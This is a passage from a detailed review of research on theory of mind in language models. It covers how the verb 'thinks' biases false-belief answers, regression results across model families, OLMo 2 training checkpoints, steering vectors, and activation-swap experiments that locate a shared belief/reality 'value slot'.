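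People rank almost exactly in the middle of the models on this measure, but what the character saw affects people more than it affects any model. Trott and colleagues infer that the statistics of language are enough to explain how people respond to "thinks" but not how they respond to a character's knowledge.

They explain the verb's effect using linguistics. "Sean knows the book is in the basket" presupposes that the book is there, because "know" is a factive verb, whereas "think" is non-factive and does not presuppose this. Speakers who are sure that Sean is right tend to say that he knows, so choosing "thinks" weakly suggests that he is wrong. Linguists call this an anti-presupposition. A model could learn it from text in which "thinks" often introduces something untrue.

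The comparison between the cues doesn't by itself show that "thinks" is responsible, because the implicit cue isn't neutral either. People can only get a book from where it is, so "goes to get the book from the" could make models more likely to answer with the real location.

*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* largely answers this objection with a test about the character who moved the object. Anna put the book in the basket herself, so "Anna thinks the book is in the" should continue with "basket" in every version. OLMo 2 13B favoured the start location instead. The other cue cannot explain this error, because an unbiased model that followed the story would get the right answer with "thinks". The error was also stronger when Sean had missed the move, as if the model had attributed his ignorance to Anna.

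Such a push can hide sensitivity. Suppose a model's log-odds are the sum of a knowledge term and a cue term. The knowledge term is +1 if the character missed the move and −1 if he saw it. The cue term is +1.5 after "thinks" and −1.5 after "goes to get".

| Passage | Knowledge term | Cue term | Log-odds | Answer | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief, "thinks" | +1 | +1.5 | +2.5 | start | yes |
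| True belief, "thinks" | −1 | +1.5 | +0.5 | start | no |
| False belief, "goes to get" | +1 | −1.5 | −0.5 | end | no |
| True belief, "goes to get" | −1 | −1.5 | −2.5 | end | yes |

The model distinguishes the two versions of the story perfectly with either cue, but its accuracy is 50%. Moving the threshold from 0 to +1.5 for "thinks" and to −1.5 for the action would raise accuracy to 100%. Shifts in the model's scores like these, or a constant preference for one answer letter, do not necessarily lower the accuracy of a newly fitted probe.

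### The 17-model regression

Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested 17 models from six families, with 270 million to 70 billion parameters. They grouped the versions of each model as base, instruct or reasoning. Reasoning models have further training to work through problems step by step. The researchers fitted a Bayesian logistic regression to every answer instead of averaging each model's accuracy. The regression predicts whether an answer is correct from the model's size and training type, the character's knowledge, the cue, and combinations of these.

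Coefficients in a logistic regression are changes in the log-odds of a correct answer, not the log-odds of the two locations. Raising e to the power of a coefficient gives the factor by which the odds of a correct answer change. For example, a factor of 2 raises odds of 1 to 1 (50%) to 2 to 1 (67%).

| Term in the regression | Coefficient (95% interval) | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Each additional billion parameters | +0.05 (0.04 to 0.07) | 1.05 |
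| Implicit instead of explicit cue | −1.11 (−1.40 to −0.84) | 0.33 |
| Extra effect of the implicit cue on true belief | +2.07 (1.70 to 2.46) | 7.9 |
| Instruct instead of base | +0.33 (0.07 to 0.57) | 1.4 |
| Extra effect of instruct with the implicit cue | +0.37 (0.02 to 0.72) | 1.4 |
| Reasoning instead of base | +0.74 (0.10 to 1.39) | 2.1 |
| Extra effect of reasoning with the implicit cue | −1.09 (−1.93 to −0.24) | 0.34 |
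| Extra effect of reasoning on true belief | −0.93 (−1.73 to −0.11) | 0.39 |

The plain effects of size, cue and tuning probably apply only where the other factors are at their reference values, although the paper presents them as overall effects. By default, the software compares each category with a reference category, and the reference categories here would be base model, false-belief passage and explicit cue. The paper's account of the extra effects fits this reading, since it treats the +0.37 for instruct models as a gain specifically on implicit false-belief passages.

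On that reading, the implicit cue cuts the odds of a correct false-belief answer to a third. For true-belief passages, the two coefficients add up to −1.11 + 2.07 = +0.96, so the same cue multiplies the odds by about 2.6. As in the invented example above, "thinks" makes a correct answer more likely when the character's belief is false and less likely when it is true.

Larger models likewise do better on false-belief passages but worse on true-belief passages. Ten billion more parameters multiply the odds of a correct answer by about 1.65, enough to raise accuracy from 50% to 62%. Part of the apparent improvement must therefore be a growing preference for the start location, but not all of it, because a change of preference alone would not produce the rise in average accuracy that Trott and colleagues found in their 41 models.

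On a benchmark with only false-belief stories, the whole shift would look like progress. Wimmer and Perner's original finding with young children was also about false beliefs, but young children find true beliefs easier, whereas the larger models do better on false beliefs. Adults also do slightly worse on the true-belief passages, but the gap is much smaller than in the models.

The size coefficient depends heavily on the few 70B models because the regression counts parameters in billions, not on a logarithmic scale. The regression also accounts for differences between model families but not between the 12 scenarios, so it treats answers to 16 versions of the same story as independent evidence. The intervals are therefore probably too narrow, which matters most for terms whose intervals barely exclude zero, such as the extra effect of instruct models with the implicit cue.

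Instruction tuning weakens the cue's effect, and reasoning training makes it much stronger. For false-belief passages, switching from the explicit to the implicit cue reduces the odds of a correct answer to 33% of their former value in base models, 48% in instruct models and 11% in reasoning models.

The net effect of reasoning training depends on the passage. Compared with base models, reasoning models have about twice the odds of being right on explicit false-belief passages, but about 0.7 times the odds on implicit ones (0.74 − 1.09 = −0.35) and 0.8 times on explicit true-belief ones (0.74 − 0.93 = −0.19). The last two differences are small, and the paper gives no intervals for them. Only two of the six families include a reasoning version. The scoring also uses the probability of the very next word, so a reasoning model cannot reason before answering. The result therefore applies to a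 model's immediate response and may not hold for the answers it would give after reasoning.

### Does instruction tuning teach cooperation?

The idea that tuning should help models reason about other people's beliefs goes back to van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues' *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2023). They tested 11 models and 73 children aged 7 to 10 on versions of the Sally-Anne test, stories about lies, jokes and sarcasm, and questions about what one person believes another intends. Several large tuned models matched the children's overall average, with GPT-4 well ahead, but no base model did.

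Van Duijn and colleagues proposed that instruction tuning helps because it rewards cooperative communication. They argue that human conversation depends on willingness to coordinate with another person's perspective, and that children grow up being rewarded for this and excluded if they refuse. Instruction tuning rewards a model for responses that suit the user, so it may strengthen the same capacity, which theory of mind tests draw on.

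Their own evidence for this was suggestive at best. Most of the tuned models were not versions of the four base models, so the comparison mixed the effect of tuning with those of size, age and training data. The prompts also differed, because tuned models answered questions while base models completed sentences. On the simplest Sally-Anne questions, the ones most similar to the 192 passages, three of the four base models did better than the children, and a tuned GPT-3 model did unusually badly. The tuned models' advantage came mainly from the other tests.

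Kouwenhoven and van Duijn, two of the three researchers behind the 17-model study, had also worked on the 2023 paper, and the study tests that paper's hypothesis. If tuning teaches a model to attend to other perspectives, it should improve answers whether the character is right or wrong, and make them depend less on the verb. The results support the second prediction better than the first. Instruct models lose less accuracy than base models when the cue is implicit, and their odds of a correct answer on implicit false-belief passages are about twice as high (0.33 + 0.37 = 0.70 in log-odds). But the coefficients in the text don't include a matching gain for true beliefs, and Kouwenhoven and colleagues call the answer "nuanced". If instruct models simply named the start location more often after an action verb, they would also do better on these false-belief passages, but worse on the true-belief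 ones.

Even a gain on all four kinds of passage would not settle whether the hypothesis is right, because Sean isn't the model's conversation partner and the task doesn't reward the model for cooperating with him. The hypothesis also needs a link between adapting to a user and working out what a third person in a story believes. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, report evidence that theory of mind and pragmatic reasoning (working out what a speaker means) are functionally integrated in language models, which would make this link more plausible.

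Another possible explanation, and a simpler one, is that tuning makes it easier to bring out an ability that pretraining has already produced. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, four worked examples raised a 7B base model's accuracy on questions that contrast a belief with reality to 95%, without any training in cooperation.

The "instruct" group can't be used to distinguish these explanations because it mixes different kinds of training. K2-V2's instruct version had only SFT, Llama 3's had SFT and DPO, and those of OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 had RLVR as well. If the reward for suiting the user is responsible, preference training should have an effect that SFT alone does not. Testing this requires a family such as OLMo 2, whose developers published a checkpoint after each training stage.

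### Why the two studies differ on instruction tuning

One study found no significant effect of instruction tuning and the other found a positive one, but they measured different things. Trott and colleagues averaged each model's results over all 192 passages. If tuning helps with some passages and hurts with others, the effects offset each other in that average. On the reading given above, the +0.33 in the 17-model regression applies only to explicit false-belief passages. It is equivalent to a rise from 50% to 58% on a quarter of the test, which would add only 2 percentage points to a model's average if nothing else changed.

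The studies also differed in statistical power. A regression on 41 averages has little power, while one on thousands of answers has a lot, though treating related answers as independent may exaggerate it. The 17-model study compares models within families, which keeps Pythia's low scores from being confused with the effect of tuning. It also includes newer models, such as Qwen 3 and Gemma 3.

A difference in scoring probably matters less. Kouwenhoven and colleagues corrected for words that begin with the target word. Without the correction, the probability of "basket" would include that of "basketball".

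The two results could therefore both hold if tuning helps modestly, and only on some kinds of passage. Comparing each base model's accuracy with that of its own tuned version, separately for the four combinations of knowledge and cue, would test this more directly than either regression. It would also match the base and chat comparisons in the probing work.

### A vector for "thinks"

To test whether the verb causes the pattern, Kouwenhoven and colleagues intervened on the activations of OLMo 2 7B Instruct. They took pairs of passages that differed only in the cue, subtracted the implicit version's last-token activations from the explicit version's, and averaged the differences to get a "think" vector. They built the vector from 11 scenarios and tested it on the twelfth, so that it contained nothing specific to the test story. They then added the vector to the model's activations, or subtracted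 it, while the model completed the sentence.

The intervention worked best in layers 10 to 12. Adding the vector to passages with the implicit cue raised accuracy on false beliefs and lowered it on true ones, just as the word "thinks" does. Subtracting it from explicit passages had the opposite effect. However, adding the vector to explicit false-belief passages lowered accuracy, although it should have pushed the model further towards the correct answer. Accuracy on these passages was already close to 100%, and the researchers suggest that doubling the signal disrupted the model.

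The vector comes from a difference in wording, not in what the character saw, but it can still raise false-belief accuracy. Anyone who scores only false-belief stories could therefore mistake a learned association with one verb for belief tracking. The same caution applies to attempts to steer models with a belief probe, such as Zhu and colleagues' experiment with DeepSeek.

It is less certain that the vector stands for "thinks" in particular. The two cues also differ in the words around the verb ("is in the" and "from the"), and one describes a state while the other describes an action. The paper reports no comparison with a random vector of the same size, or with other verbs such as "believes" and "assumes", which the researchers suggest as a next step. Researchers could also fit a probe for the character's belief to activations from passages with "thinks" and apply it unchanged to passages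 with "goes to get". This would show whether the verb shifts a shared representation of the belief or the model represents the belief differently after each cue.

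## OLMo 2 from early pretraining to the final tuned model

Two studies from 2026 examine when in training OLMo 2 models start to answer false-belief questions correctly, which comparing finished models can't show. OLMo 2 is a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. Both studies give successive versions of the models the 192 passages in which someone moves an object with or without the main character watching. They measure the models' answers and don't use probes.

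### Public training data and checkpoints

OLMo 2's developers published its training data, so researchers can search it for test items. With closed models, they have to rely on indirect signs, such as whether a model reproduces benchmark items. Chan, Yim and colleagues (2025) ran this check for theory-of-mind benchmarks in *XToM* and found that some output matched the story patterns of the older benchmark ToMi, or even whole items. Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched OLMo 2's training data and found no copies of the 192 passages.

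The developers also released checkpoints, copies of the model's weights saved at many points during training. The checkpoints cover these stages:

- stage 1 of pretraining, on 4 trillion tokens for the 1B model, 3.9 trillion for 7B and 5 trillion for 13B
- mid-training, a shorter stage on more specialised data
- SFT
- DPO
- RLVR

According to *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026), the developers ran mid-training several times with the data in different orders, then merged several of the resulting models at 7B and at 13B. The finished base models of these sizes therefore don't come from a single run. Kouwenhoven and colleagues saw no clear difference between the start and end of mid-training, and left mid-training out of their main analysis.

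### How size and amount of text combine

In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott followed three OLMo 2 models (1B, 7B and 13B) and four Pythia models (14M to 12B) through pretraining. The Pythia models trained on 299 billion tokens, less than a tenth as many as the OLMo 2 models.

Pythia stayed at chance at every size. OLMo 2 1B also did not improve, despite training on 4 trillion tokens. OLMo 2 7B and 13B improved only towards the end of stage 1. In a regression over all the checkpoints, larger models gained more accuracy from additional text than smaller ones did.

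Averaged over its checkpoints, Pythia-12B answered 64% of true-belief passages and 34% of false-belief passages correctly, for a mean of 49%. These scores don't show partial success, because the model named the end location about two thirds of the time whether or not the character had watched the move.

Pythia may have failed only because its training stopped too early, so this failure isn't evidence against its data or architecture. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that OLMo 2 7B needed at least 300 billion tokens, about as many as Pythia was trained on, before its overall accuracy stayed above chance. Bortoletto and colleagues gave a similar explanation for Pythia's weak probe results. Comparing Pythia-12B with an OLMo 2 13B checkpoint from around 300 billion tokens would show whether the two families differ after training on the same amount of text.

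### Grammar before beliefs

Kouwenhoven and colleagues also tracked the models' grammar with BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs covering 67 grammatical phenomena. In each pair, the model should give the acceptable sentence the higher probability. They report that OLMo 2 exceeded 80% on BLiMP after 0.05% of its training tokens and rose above chance on the false-belief task after 12.5%.

These figures are inconsistent, since 12.5% is 250 times 0.05%. The figure for grammar should probably be 0.5%. The paper's appendix gives 25 billion tokens for grammar and at least 300 billion for the false-belief task in the 7B model, or about 0.6% and 8% of stage 1.

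The models reach the grammar threshold much earlier by either count, even though it is far stricter (80%, compared with anything above 50% for the false-belief task). The date for the false-belief task is less certain because accuracy on the belief passages fluctuated from checkpoint to checkpoint, while BLiMP accuracy stayed high for the rest of training. In the 7B model, accuracy on the false-belief passages fell, and the overall score was above chance only because the model did well on true beliefs.

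### Answers at the end of pretraining

At the last checkpoint of stage 1, before any tuning, the models had the following accuracies. Each figure covers 48 passages.

| Passages | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief, implicit cue | 25.0% | 4.2% | 54.2% | 83.3% |
| False belief, explicit cue | 29.2% | 56.2% | 93.8% | 97.9% |
| True belief, implicit cue | 77.1% | 100% | 89.6% | 75.0% |
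| True belief, explicit cue | 75.0% | 68.8% | 18.8% | 35.4% |

In the three larger models, the explicit cue ("thinks") raises accuracy on false beliefs and lowers it on true beliefs. The table and the paper's other results contradict a statement in the paper that the cue hurts false-belief answers.

F − T is the share of start-location answers on false-belief passages minus the share on true-belief passages. Computing it for each cue separates the effect of what the character saw from the effect of the verb.

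| Difference, in percentage points | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit cue | 2 | 4 | 44 | 58 |
| Explicit cue | 4 | 25 | 13 | 33 |

What the character saw hardly affects the 1B model's answers. It affects the 7B model's answers only after "thinks"; after an action verb, that model named the end location in 94 of 96 passages. It strongly affects the 13B and 32B models' answers after an action verb, and the 32B model's effect of 58 points is not far below the roughly 65 points for people across all passages. After "thinks", the 13B model named the start location in 84 of 96 passages, so its 93.8% score on explicit false beliefs comes mostly from a tendency to give that answer whatever the character saw.

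Averaged over all four rows, accuracy rises with size, from 52% at 1B to 57% at 7B, 64% at 13B and 73% at 32B. But in the 41-model study, the 13B model outscored the 32B model. That study tested finished models and scored words slightly differently, so which of the two scores higher may depend on those differences.

Rivière and colleagues noticed that near the end of stage 1, the 13B model's accuracy on implicit false-belief passages, which averaged 30% over the checkpoints, jumped to just above chance. At about the same time, its accuracy on explicit true-belief passages fell sharply. In both cases, the model was naming the start location more often.

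The jump could therefore have come from a general shift towards the start location that pushed the log-odds for false-belief passages above zero, even if the model's sensitivity to what the character saw had grown gradually.

### Basic facts about the story

Rivière and colleagues also tested whether the models could report simple facts about the scene, an ability they call situation modeling. They replaced the last sentence of each passage with one of four others, for a total of 768 items. In the story where Sean puts his book in a box and Anna moves it to a basket, the new sentences would be:

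| Sentence to complete | Correct answer | OLMo 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| At the start of the story, Sean put the book in the | box | learned before beliefs, and generally more accurate |
| At the end of the story, the book was in the | basket | learned before beliefs, and generally more accurate |
| The person who moved the book to the basket was | Anna | learned before beliefs, and generally more accurate |
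| The person who put the book in the box was | Sean | tends to favour Anna |

The results for locations are convincing because the two sentences have opposite answers, so a model that always preferred one location would get one of them wrong. The results for people are not convincing, because a model that always favours Anna will be right about who moved the book and wrong about who first put it away, without tracking either. The same bias appeared when the researchers changed the sentences to differ only in the location, which rules out the choice of verb as the cause.

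Rivière and colleagues find it striking that the model can identify the person who moved the object yet misjudge what she believes. This is less striking if a bias produces the model's correct answer about her. The error about her belief is still large. What Sean saw should have no effect on Anna's belief, but in their regression it changed the log-odds of the two locations by about 1.35, or a factor of 2.5 in the odds. For comparison, the verb "thinks" changed the log-odds by about 3.2, or a factor of nine in the odds.

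A model doesn't need to know who put the object where to work out what each character believes in these passages, although the researchers argue that it should. A person would probably use that information, but a model could link the main character's absence during the move with the first location and never represent who put the book there. The confusion about people is some evidence that OLMo 2 13B does something like this.

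Newer models also identify facts more accurately than they identify who had access to them. In *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model recovered 93.1% of the facts about household scenes but only 33.8% of the entries for who had access to them. Supplying the access information raised accuracy on beliefs from 49.3% to 60.2% in this model, and from 62.8% to 91.4% in a 27-billion-parameter model. Most of the larger model's errors about beliefs therefore came from failing to identify who had access to which facts. The smaller model still made many errors with that information, so it also had trouble using it.

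### The effects of SFT, DPO and RLVR

Both studies tested OLMo 2 after each stage of post-training, but they show these results only in graphs, so the effect sizes are approximate at best.

Rivière and colleagues found that the 13B model improved markedly on false-belief passages with the implicit cue, which they attribute to SFT and DPO. Accuracy on passages with the explicit cue hardly changed. The model was already at 94% on explicit false beliefs before tuning, so it had little room to improve. But it was at only 19% on explicit true beliefs, where it had far more room to improve than on any other kind of passage. If tuning had generally improved the model's tracking of beliefs, accuracy should have risen there too.

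Kouwenhoven and colleagues report a similar pattern across sizes. SFT and DPO helped somewhat on false beliefs in the smaller models and least in the 32B model, which had little room to improve. Post-training mostly had no effect on true beliefs, but accuracy fell considerably in the 1B model with the implicit cue and markedly in the 32B model. Neither study reports a separate gain from RLVR, which is plausible because RLVR rewards things like correct solutions to math problems.

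Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the 32B model has learned the general form of false-belief stories and gives the usual answer even where it is wrong. This fits its scores before tuning, when it already named the start location in 65% of explicit true-belief passages. Post-training may therefore only have strengthened an existing preference. Strengthening it could raise the model's average false-belief accuracy by at most about 9 points, but could lower its true-belief accuracy by far more.

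The gain at 13B is harder to explain as a change of preference, because accuracy on true beliefs did not fall much. Still, a shift in log-odds can raise accuracy on both kinds of passage if the threshold was badly placed before. Researchers could check this by pairing each false-belief passage with its true-belief counterpart and counting how often the false-belief version gets the higher log-odds. A shift that affects both versions equally would not change this count.

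These results only weakly support the hypothesis that tuning, by rewarding cooperation, teaches models to take other people's perspectives, because answers about true beliefs did not improve. DPO seems to help, as the hypothesis predicts, but in OLMo 2 it always follows SFT, so the checkpoints show only DPO's effect on a model that has already been through SFT.

### Training directly on theory-of-mind tasks

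*Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025) reports that training models directly on theory-of-mind questions with reinforcement learning raised performance by about 40% on Hi-ToM, a benchmark of nested beliefs (such as what one person thinks another thinks). The training used up to three levels of nesting, but accuracy also rose on questions with four levels, from 24% to 86% in a model with only 0.5 billion parameters.

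Sarangi and Salam (2025) give a reason to doubt such gains in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on seven combinations of three datasets. After training on Hi-ToM, the model answered 73% of one-level questions and 94% of four-level questions correctly, although questions should get harder with each level of nested belief. On OpenToM, which they kept out of training, the seven trained models scored between 56.9% and 61.8%. The original model scored 59.2% when prompted to reason step by step.

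*From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (Zhong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) identified a shortcut that could explain the reversed difficulty. In Hi-ToM, the right answer is nearly always where the object was when the first person in the chain left the scene. This rule alone scores 95% overall and 99% on questions with three or four levels. The paper found shortcuts in four of eight popular datasets, including all three that Sarangi and Salam used for training. It then compared training on data with and without known shortcuts, again with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

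| Trained on | Tested on | Untrained | SFT | Reinforcement learning with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploreToM (has shortcuts) | ExploreToM | 62.0% | 95.8% | 94.3% |
| ExploreToM (has shortcuts) | Hi-ToM | 43.6% | 34.2% | 35.3% |
| OpenToM | OpenToM | 46.4% | 83.1% | 89.1% |
| OpenToM | ToMATO | 67.5% | 56.8% | 70.4% |
| OpenToM | ExploreToM | 62.0% | 63.5% | 71.0% |

Training on ExploreToM produced nearly perfect scores on that dataset but worse scores on Hi-ToM. After training on OpenToM, the model that learned to reason before answering improved on both of the other datasets, by 9 points on ExploreToM and only about 3 on ToMATO. Zhong and colleagues take this as evidence that theory-of-mind skills can transfer. The ExploreToM gain is weak evidence because that dataset is one of those their own audit flagged. Transfer between datasets therefore seems possible but much smaller than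 the gains on the training task.

These results also come from models that write out their reasoning. Even if the improvement transfers, it could come from better use of the written steps, with no change in how well a character's belief can be decoded while the model reads the story.

### What the order of appearance supports

Neither instruction tuning nor preference training is necessary for a model to take account of what a character saw. The best evidence is the 32B model at the end of stage 1 of pretraining, which answered 83% of false-belief passages and 75% of true-belief passages correctly with the implicit cue. It had not yet gone through mid-training, whose data include FLAN, a collection of instruction datasets.

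The result does not show which part of the pretraining text is responsible. It could be stories like the Sally-Anne test or ordinary writing about people who are mistaken. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest pretraining a model on text without the standard false-belief stories. If such a model still did well, familiarity with the test format would not be enough to explain its performance.

The order in which the abilities appear (grammar, then the locations of objects, then beliefs about those locations) also has more than one possible explanation. Belief tracking may build on the tracking of facts, or the tasks may be unrelated but differ in difficulty. Removing information about the object's location from the activations could help to decide between these explanations. If this damaged answers about beliefs much more than answers to unrelated questions of similar difficulty, belief tracking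 would probably depend on that information.

### Looking inside intermediate checkpoints

A model's answers can't show when the underlying representations first appear, because the model may hold information long before it can report it. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, give an example from OLMo 3 32B, a later model in the same series. They added a vector to the activations of one of nine sentences, then asked the model to identify that sentence.

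After 8.4 billion tokens of training, a linear probe identified the sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were at chance (11.1%). In the finished base model, the probe reached 99.1% and the answers 89.6%. The finished model's answer accuracy fell to 37.7% when the researchers added the vector at layer 6 instead of layer 0.

This task is much easier for a probe than decoding a character's belief, because the added vector was four times as long as a typical activation and the model did not have to infer anything. But it shows that when a model first answers correctly can be a misleading guide to when the representation formed. If the belief of a character like Sean became decodable early in OLMo 2's pretraining, the late improvement in answers would mean that the model had learned to use a representation it already had. If decodability and accuracy rose together, the representation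 itself would more likely have formed late in pretraining.

Rubin and colleagues also found that the probe reached 37.2% on the model before training, compared with 11.3% for a probe with shuffled labels. The architecture and random weights alone carried some of the information to the last token. Belief probes on checkpoints would need the same comparison with an untrained network. Random layers also combine their inputs nonlinearly, so a combination of what the statement names and what the character saw could be partly decodable by accident.

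Parts of a mechanism can also appear at different times. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) examined how OLMo 2 1B and 7B learn to use labels given in a prompt. Both could copy a repeated label at the earliest checkpoints tested, after 21 billion and 42 billion tokens. By 630 billion tokens, the 7B model could also retrieve the right label when each label occurred only once, but the 1B model never could.

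Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, used an AI system that designs and runs its own experiments to examine the internals of Pythia-1B at successive checkpoints, on a task that does involve beliefs. The prompts state a false belief, such as James believing that the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, and then ask either where the final really is or where James thinks it is. The study switched off attention heads and measured the effect on the answers, so it shows what the model used, not what a probe can decode.

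Switching off a single head in layer 4 reduced accuracy on James's belief from 86% to 34%, but reduced accuracy on reality only from 78% to 71%. Switching off three other heads reduced accuracy on reality to 21% and raised accuracy on James's belief to 100%. Accuracy on beliefs was already high after 2,000 of the 143,000 training steps, while accuracy on reality rose later and more gradually.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the heads for beliefs form alongside the ability they support. Their results fit that conclusion better for questions about reality than for questions about beliefs. Accuracy on James's belief was high by step 2,000, but the effect of switching off the layer 4 head kept growing after that, so the early answers probably relied partly on something other than that head.

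A model can also do this task without inferring a belief, by copying "Los Angeles" from the prompt, where it appears directly after the statement that James believes it. Copying would explain why accuracy on beliefs rises so early and becomes perfect when heads that favour the true answer are switched off. It would also explain why Pythia-1B does well here but stays at chance on the passages about Sean, where it has to infer the belief from what he saw.

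## Keeping belief and reality apart in Qwen, Mistral and OLMo 2

A model can answer a question about a stated belief by copying it, but it has to infer an unstated one. Oliver Steele, Jiangtao Wen and Yuxing Han tested models on both kinds of belief in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*. They also swapped small parts of the models' activations to find out what determines whether a model answers with a character's belief or the facts. Their main interventions used the base models Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B. Some tests also used the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-2-7B.

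### The test sentences

Each text ends just before a colour word, which the model has to supply.

| Kind of belief | Text | Sentence to complete | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred | Anna paints a cup blue, then Ben paints it red. Carol sees only Anna. | Carol thinks the cup is | blue |
| Stated | Anna believes that the cup is blue. | Anna thinks the cup is | blue |
| Belief against reality | Anna believes that the cup is blue. In reality it is red. | Anna thinks the cup is | blue |
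| | | In fact the cup is | red |
| Second-order (a belief about a belief) | Ben thinks that the cup is blue. Anna knows that it is red. | Anna thinks Ben thinks the cup is | blue |

Every item that tests inferred or false beliefs mentions two colours, so a model can't pass by repeating the only colour in the text. One 3B model got 94% of second-order items right when the text had a single colour, but only 28% when it had two.

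The researchers also randomised the order of the clauses and compared accuracy between the two orders. A model that repeats the last colour does well in one order and badly in the other.

In the painting stories, however, the last colour is also the cup's real colour, because the second coat covers the first. Carol's belief is true if she sees only the second painter and false if she sees only the first. A gap between the two orders therefore can't show whether a model is repeating the last colour or giving the cup's real colour.

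### The threshold between 3B and 7B

Three models of about 3 billion parameters failed the painting stories without worked examples in the prompt. Qwen2.5-3B tended to answer with the last colour. Pythia-2.8B's accuracy halved when Carol had seen the first painter. The researchers call this pure recency, but a model that always repeated the last colour would get all of those items wrong. Falcon3-3B was unreliable. Three 7B models answered correctly regardless of order.

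According to the summary page for *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, the same three families fail at 3B and succeed at 7B. But the paper shows this change within a family only for Qwen. The other models at the two sizes come from different families, so differences in training data could explain part of the difference between 3B and 7B.

The threshold also depends on the prompt. With four worked examples, the 3B model reached 87% on the painting stories in either order, so it could already infer a belief from what a character saw. It still failed when the text contrasted a belief with reality. The examples for that task raised the 7B base model to 95% but taught the 3B model a rule that depended on clause order. The researchers conclude that the 3B model cannot keep a belief separate from reality.

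Qwen2.5-3B's activations contain information about both what is real and what is only depicted or believed. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave the model texts in which an object had one colour in reality and another in a painting, a dream or someone's belief, then probed the activations at a later mention of the object. With paintings, the probes recovered the real colour 96% of the time and the painted one 94%, where guessing would give 25%. Across nine kinds of context, including belief, accuracy for the non-actual colour was 89–95%. It fell to 69–84% when the wording varied, which is still far above chance.

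The same model also answered 93% of questions correctly when one object had different colours in two contexts. Their wording may have made these questions easier. In *mental spaces*, a set of test sentences that accompanies the two papers but is not the exact data behind their numbers, such questions often repeat a phrase from the text, like "In the dream, the cat is". The 3B model may therefore have trouble with beliefs because it has difficulty finding the right colour when the question uses different words from the text.

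### Swapping blue for red

The researchers used distributed alignment search, a method from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), to find what controls the answers. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes it as a change of coordinates that puts separate variables in separate groups of coordinates. Researchers can then change one variable without changing the others.

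Suppose that a model reads "Anna believes the cup is blue" and answers "blue" when asked what Anna thinks. The researchers run the model on a second text, the donor, which has "red" instead. They copy a small part of the donor's activation into the first run:

h′ = h + R Rᵀ (h_donor − h)

Here h is the original activation, and the columns of R are a few perpendicular directions of length one. R Rᵀ keeps only the part of the difference between the donor activation and h that lies along those directions. For example, if the only direction were the first coordinate, an original activation of (3, 1, 4) and a donor of (−2, 5, 0) would give (−2, 1, 4). If the model answers "red" after this replacement, those directions control which colour it names.

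The search adjusts R so that the swap makes the donor's colour as likely as possible, while the model's weights stay fixed. In the companion paper, this took about 150 training steps on 160 to 240 items.

A comparison with random directions is necessary because even an arbitrary swap can change answers. In one of the companion paper's tests on Qwen2.5-3B, a single random direction moved 58% of answers to the colour in a painting. The difference between average activations, which is often used for steering, did no better. One learned direction moved 88% of answers, and four learned directions moved all of them. Steering studies that average activations without a random comparison, such as the experiment with the "think" vector, are therefore harder to interpret.

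The researchers then apply directions trained on one kind of question to another kind and compute

transfer = (effect on the other question − random effect) / (effect on its own question − random effect)

A transfer of 0 means the directions do no better than random ones on the other question, and a transfer of 1 means they work as well on it as on their own question.

### A slot for the colour

Stated and inferred beliefs share most of these directions. In the base models, transfer between the two was 0.74 to 0.97. The subspaces have about three dimensions in common, out of several thousand in the residual stream.

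What a character sees affects the models' answers about her inferred beliefs much more than their answers about her stated ones. When the researchers changed which painter the observer sees, the answer about her inferred belief changed in 99% of cases in Qwen2.5-7B and 99.5% in Mistral-7B. Adding a sentence about what Anna saw left answers about her stated belief unchanged in 100% and 95% of cases, respectively. The researchers list as a limitation that this test alters the text and measures answers, so it doesn't locate the computation inside the model. They assume that the model produces an inferred belief through a lookback, which *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* describes as retrieving earlier information when a question calls for it.

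A model could pass the painting stories without understanding that seeing leads to believing, by finding the painter whom Carol sees and giving that painter's colour. A test on GPT-4o mini, which measured only answers, makes this less likely to be the full explanation. In the test, the story stated a character's belief about an object's colour, and then someone repainted the object. The model switched to the new colour in 91% of cases when the character saw the repainting, and kept the stated colour in 84% of cases when the character didn't.

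The main result is that, in texts containing both a belief and the facts, directions trained to change the answer about Anna's belief changed the answer about reality almost as well, and vice versa. The researchers therefore call this subspace a value slot, because it holds a colour but does not control whether that colour is the one Anna believes or the real one.

| Model | Belief / reality questions right | Value slot: transfer between the two questions | Router: largest effect on the wrong question |
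|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 98% / 100% | 0.95 | 0.16 |
| Mistral-7B | 96% / 97% | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 90% / 97% | 0.87 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82% / 98% | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 93% / 99% | 0.92 | 0.20 |

Random directions reached only 0.03 in the slot test. The base models needed worked examples in the prompt to answer both questions. These examples used different verbs and sentence patterns from the test items, so the models could not learn from them which clause to copy. Transfer stayed high at five depths in Qwen2.5-7B and was 0.94 in Qwen2.5-14B when materials replaced colours.

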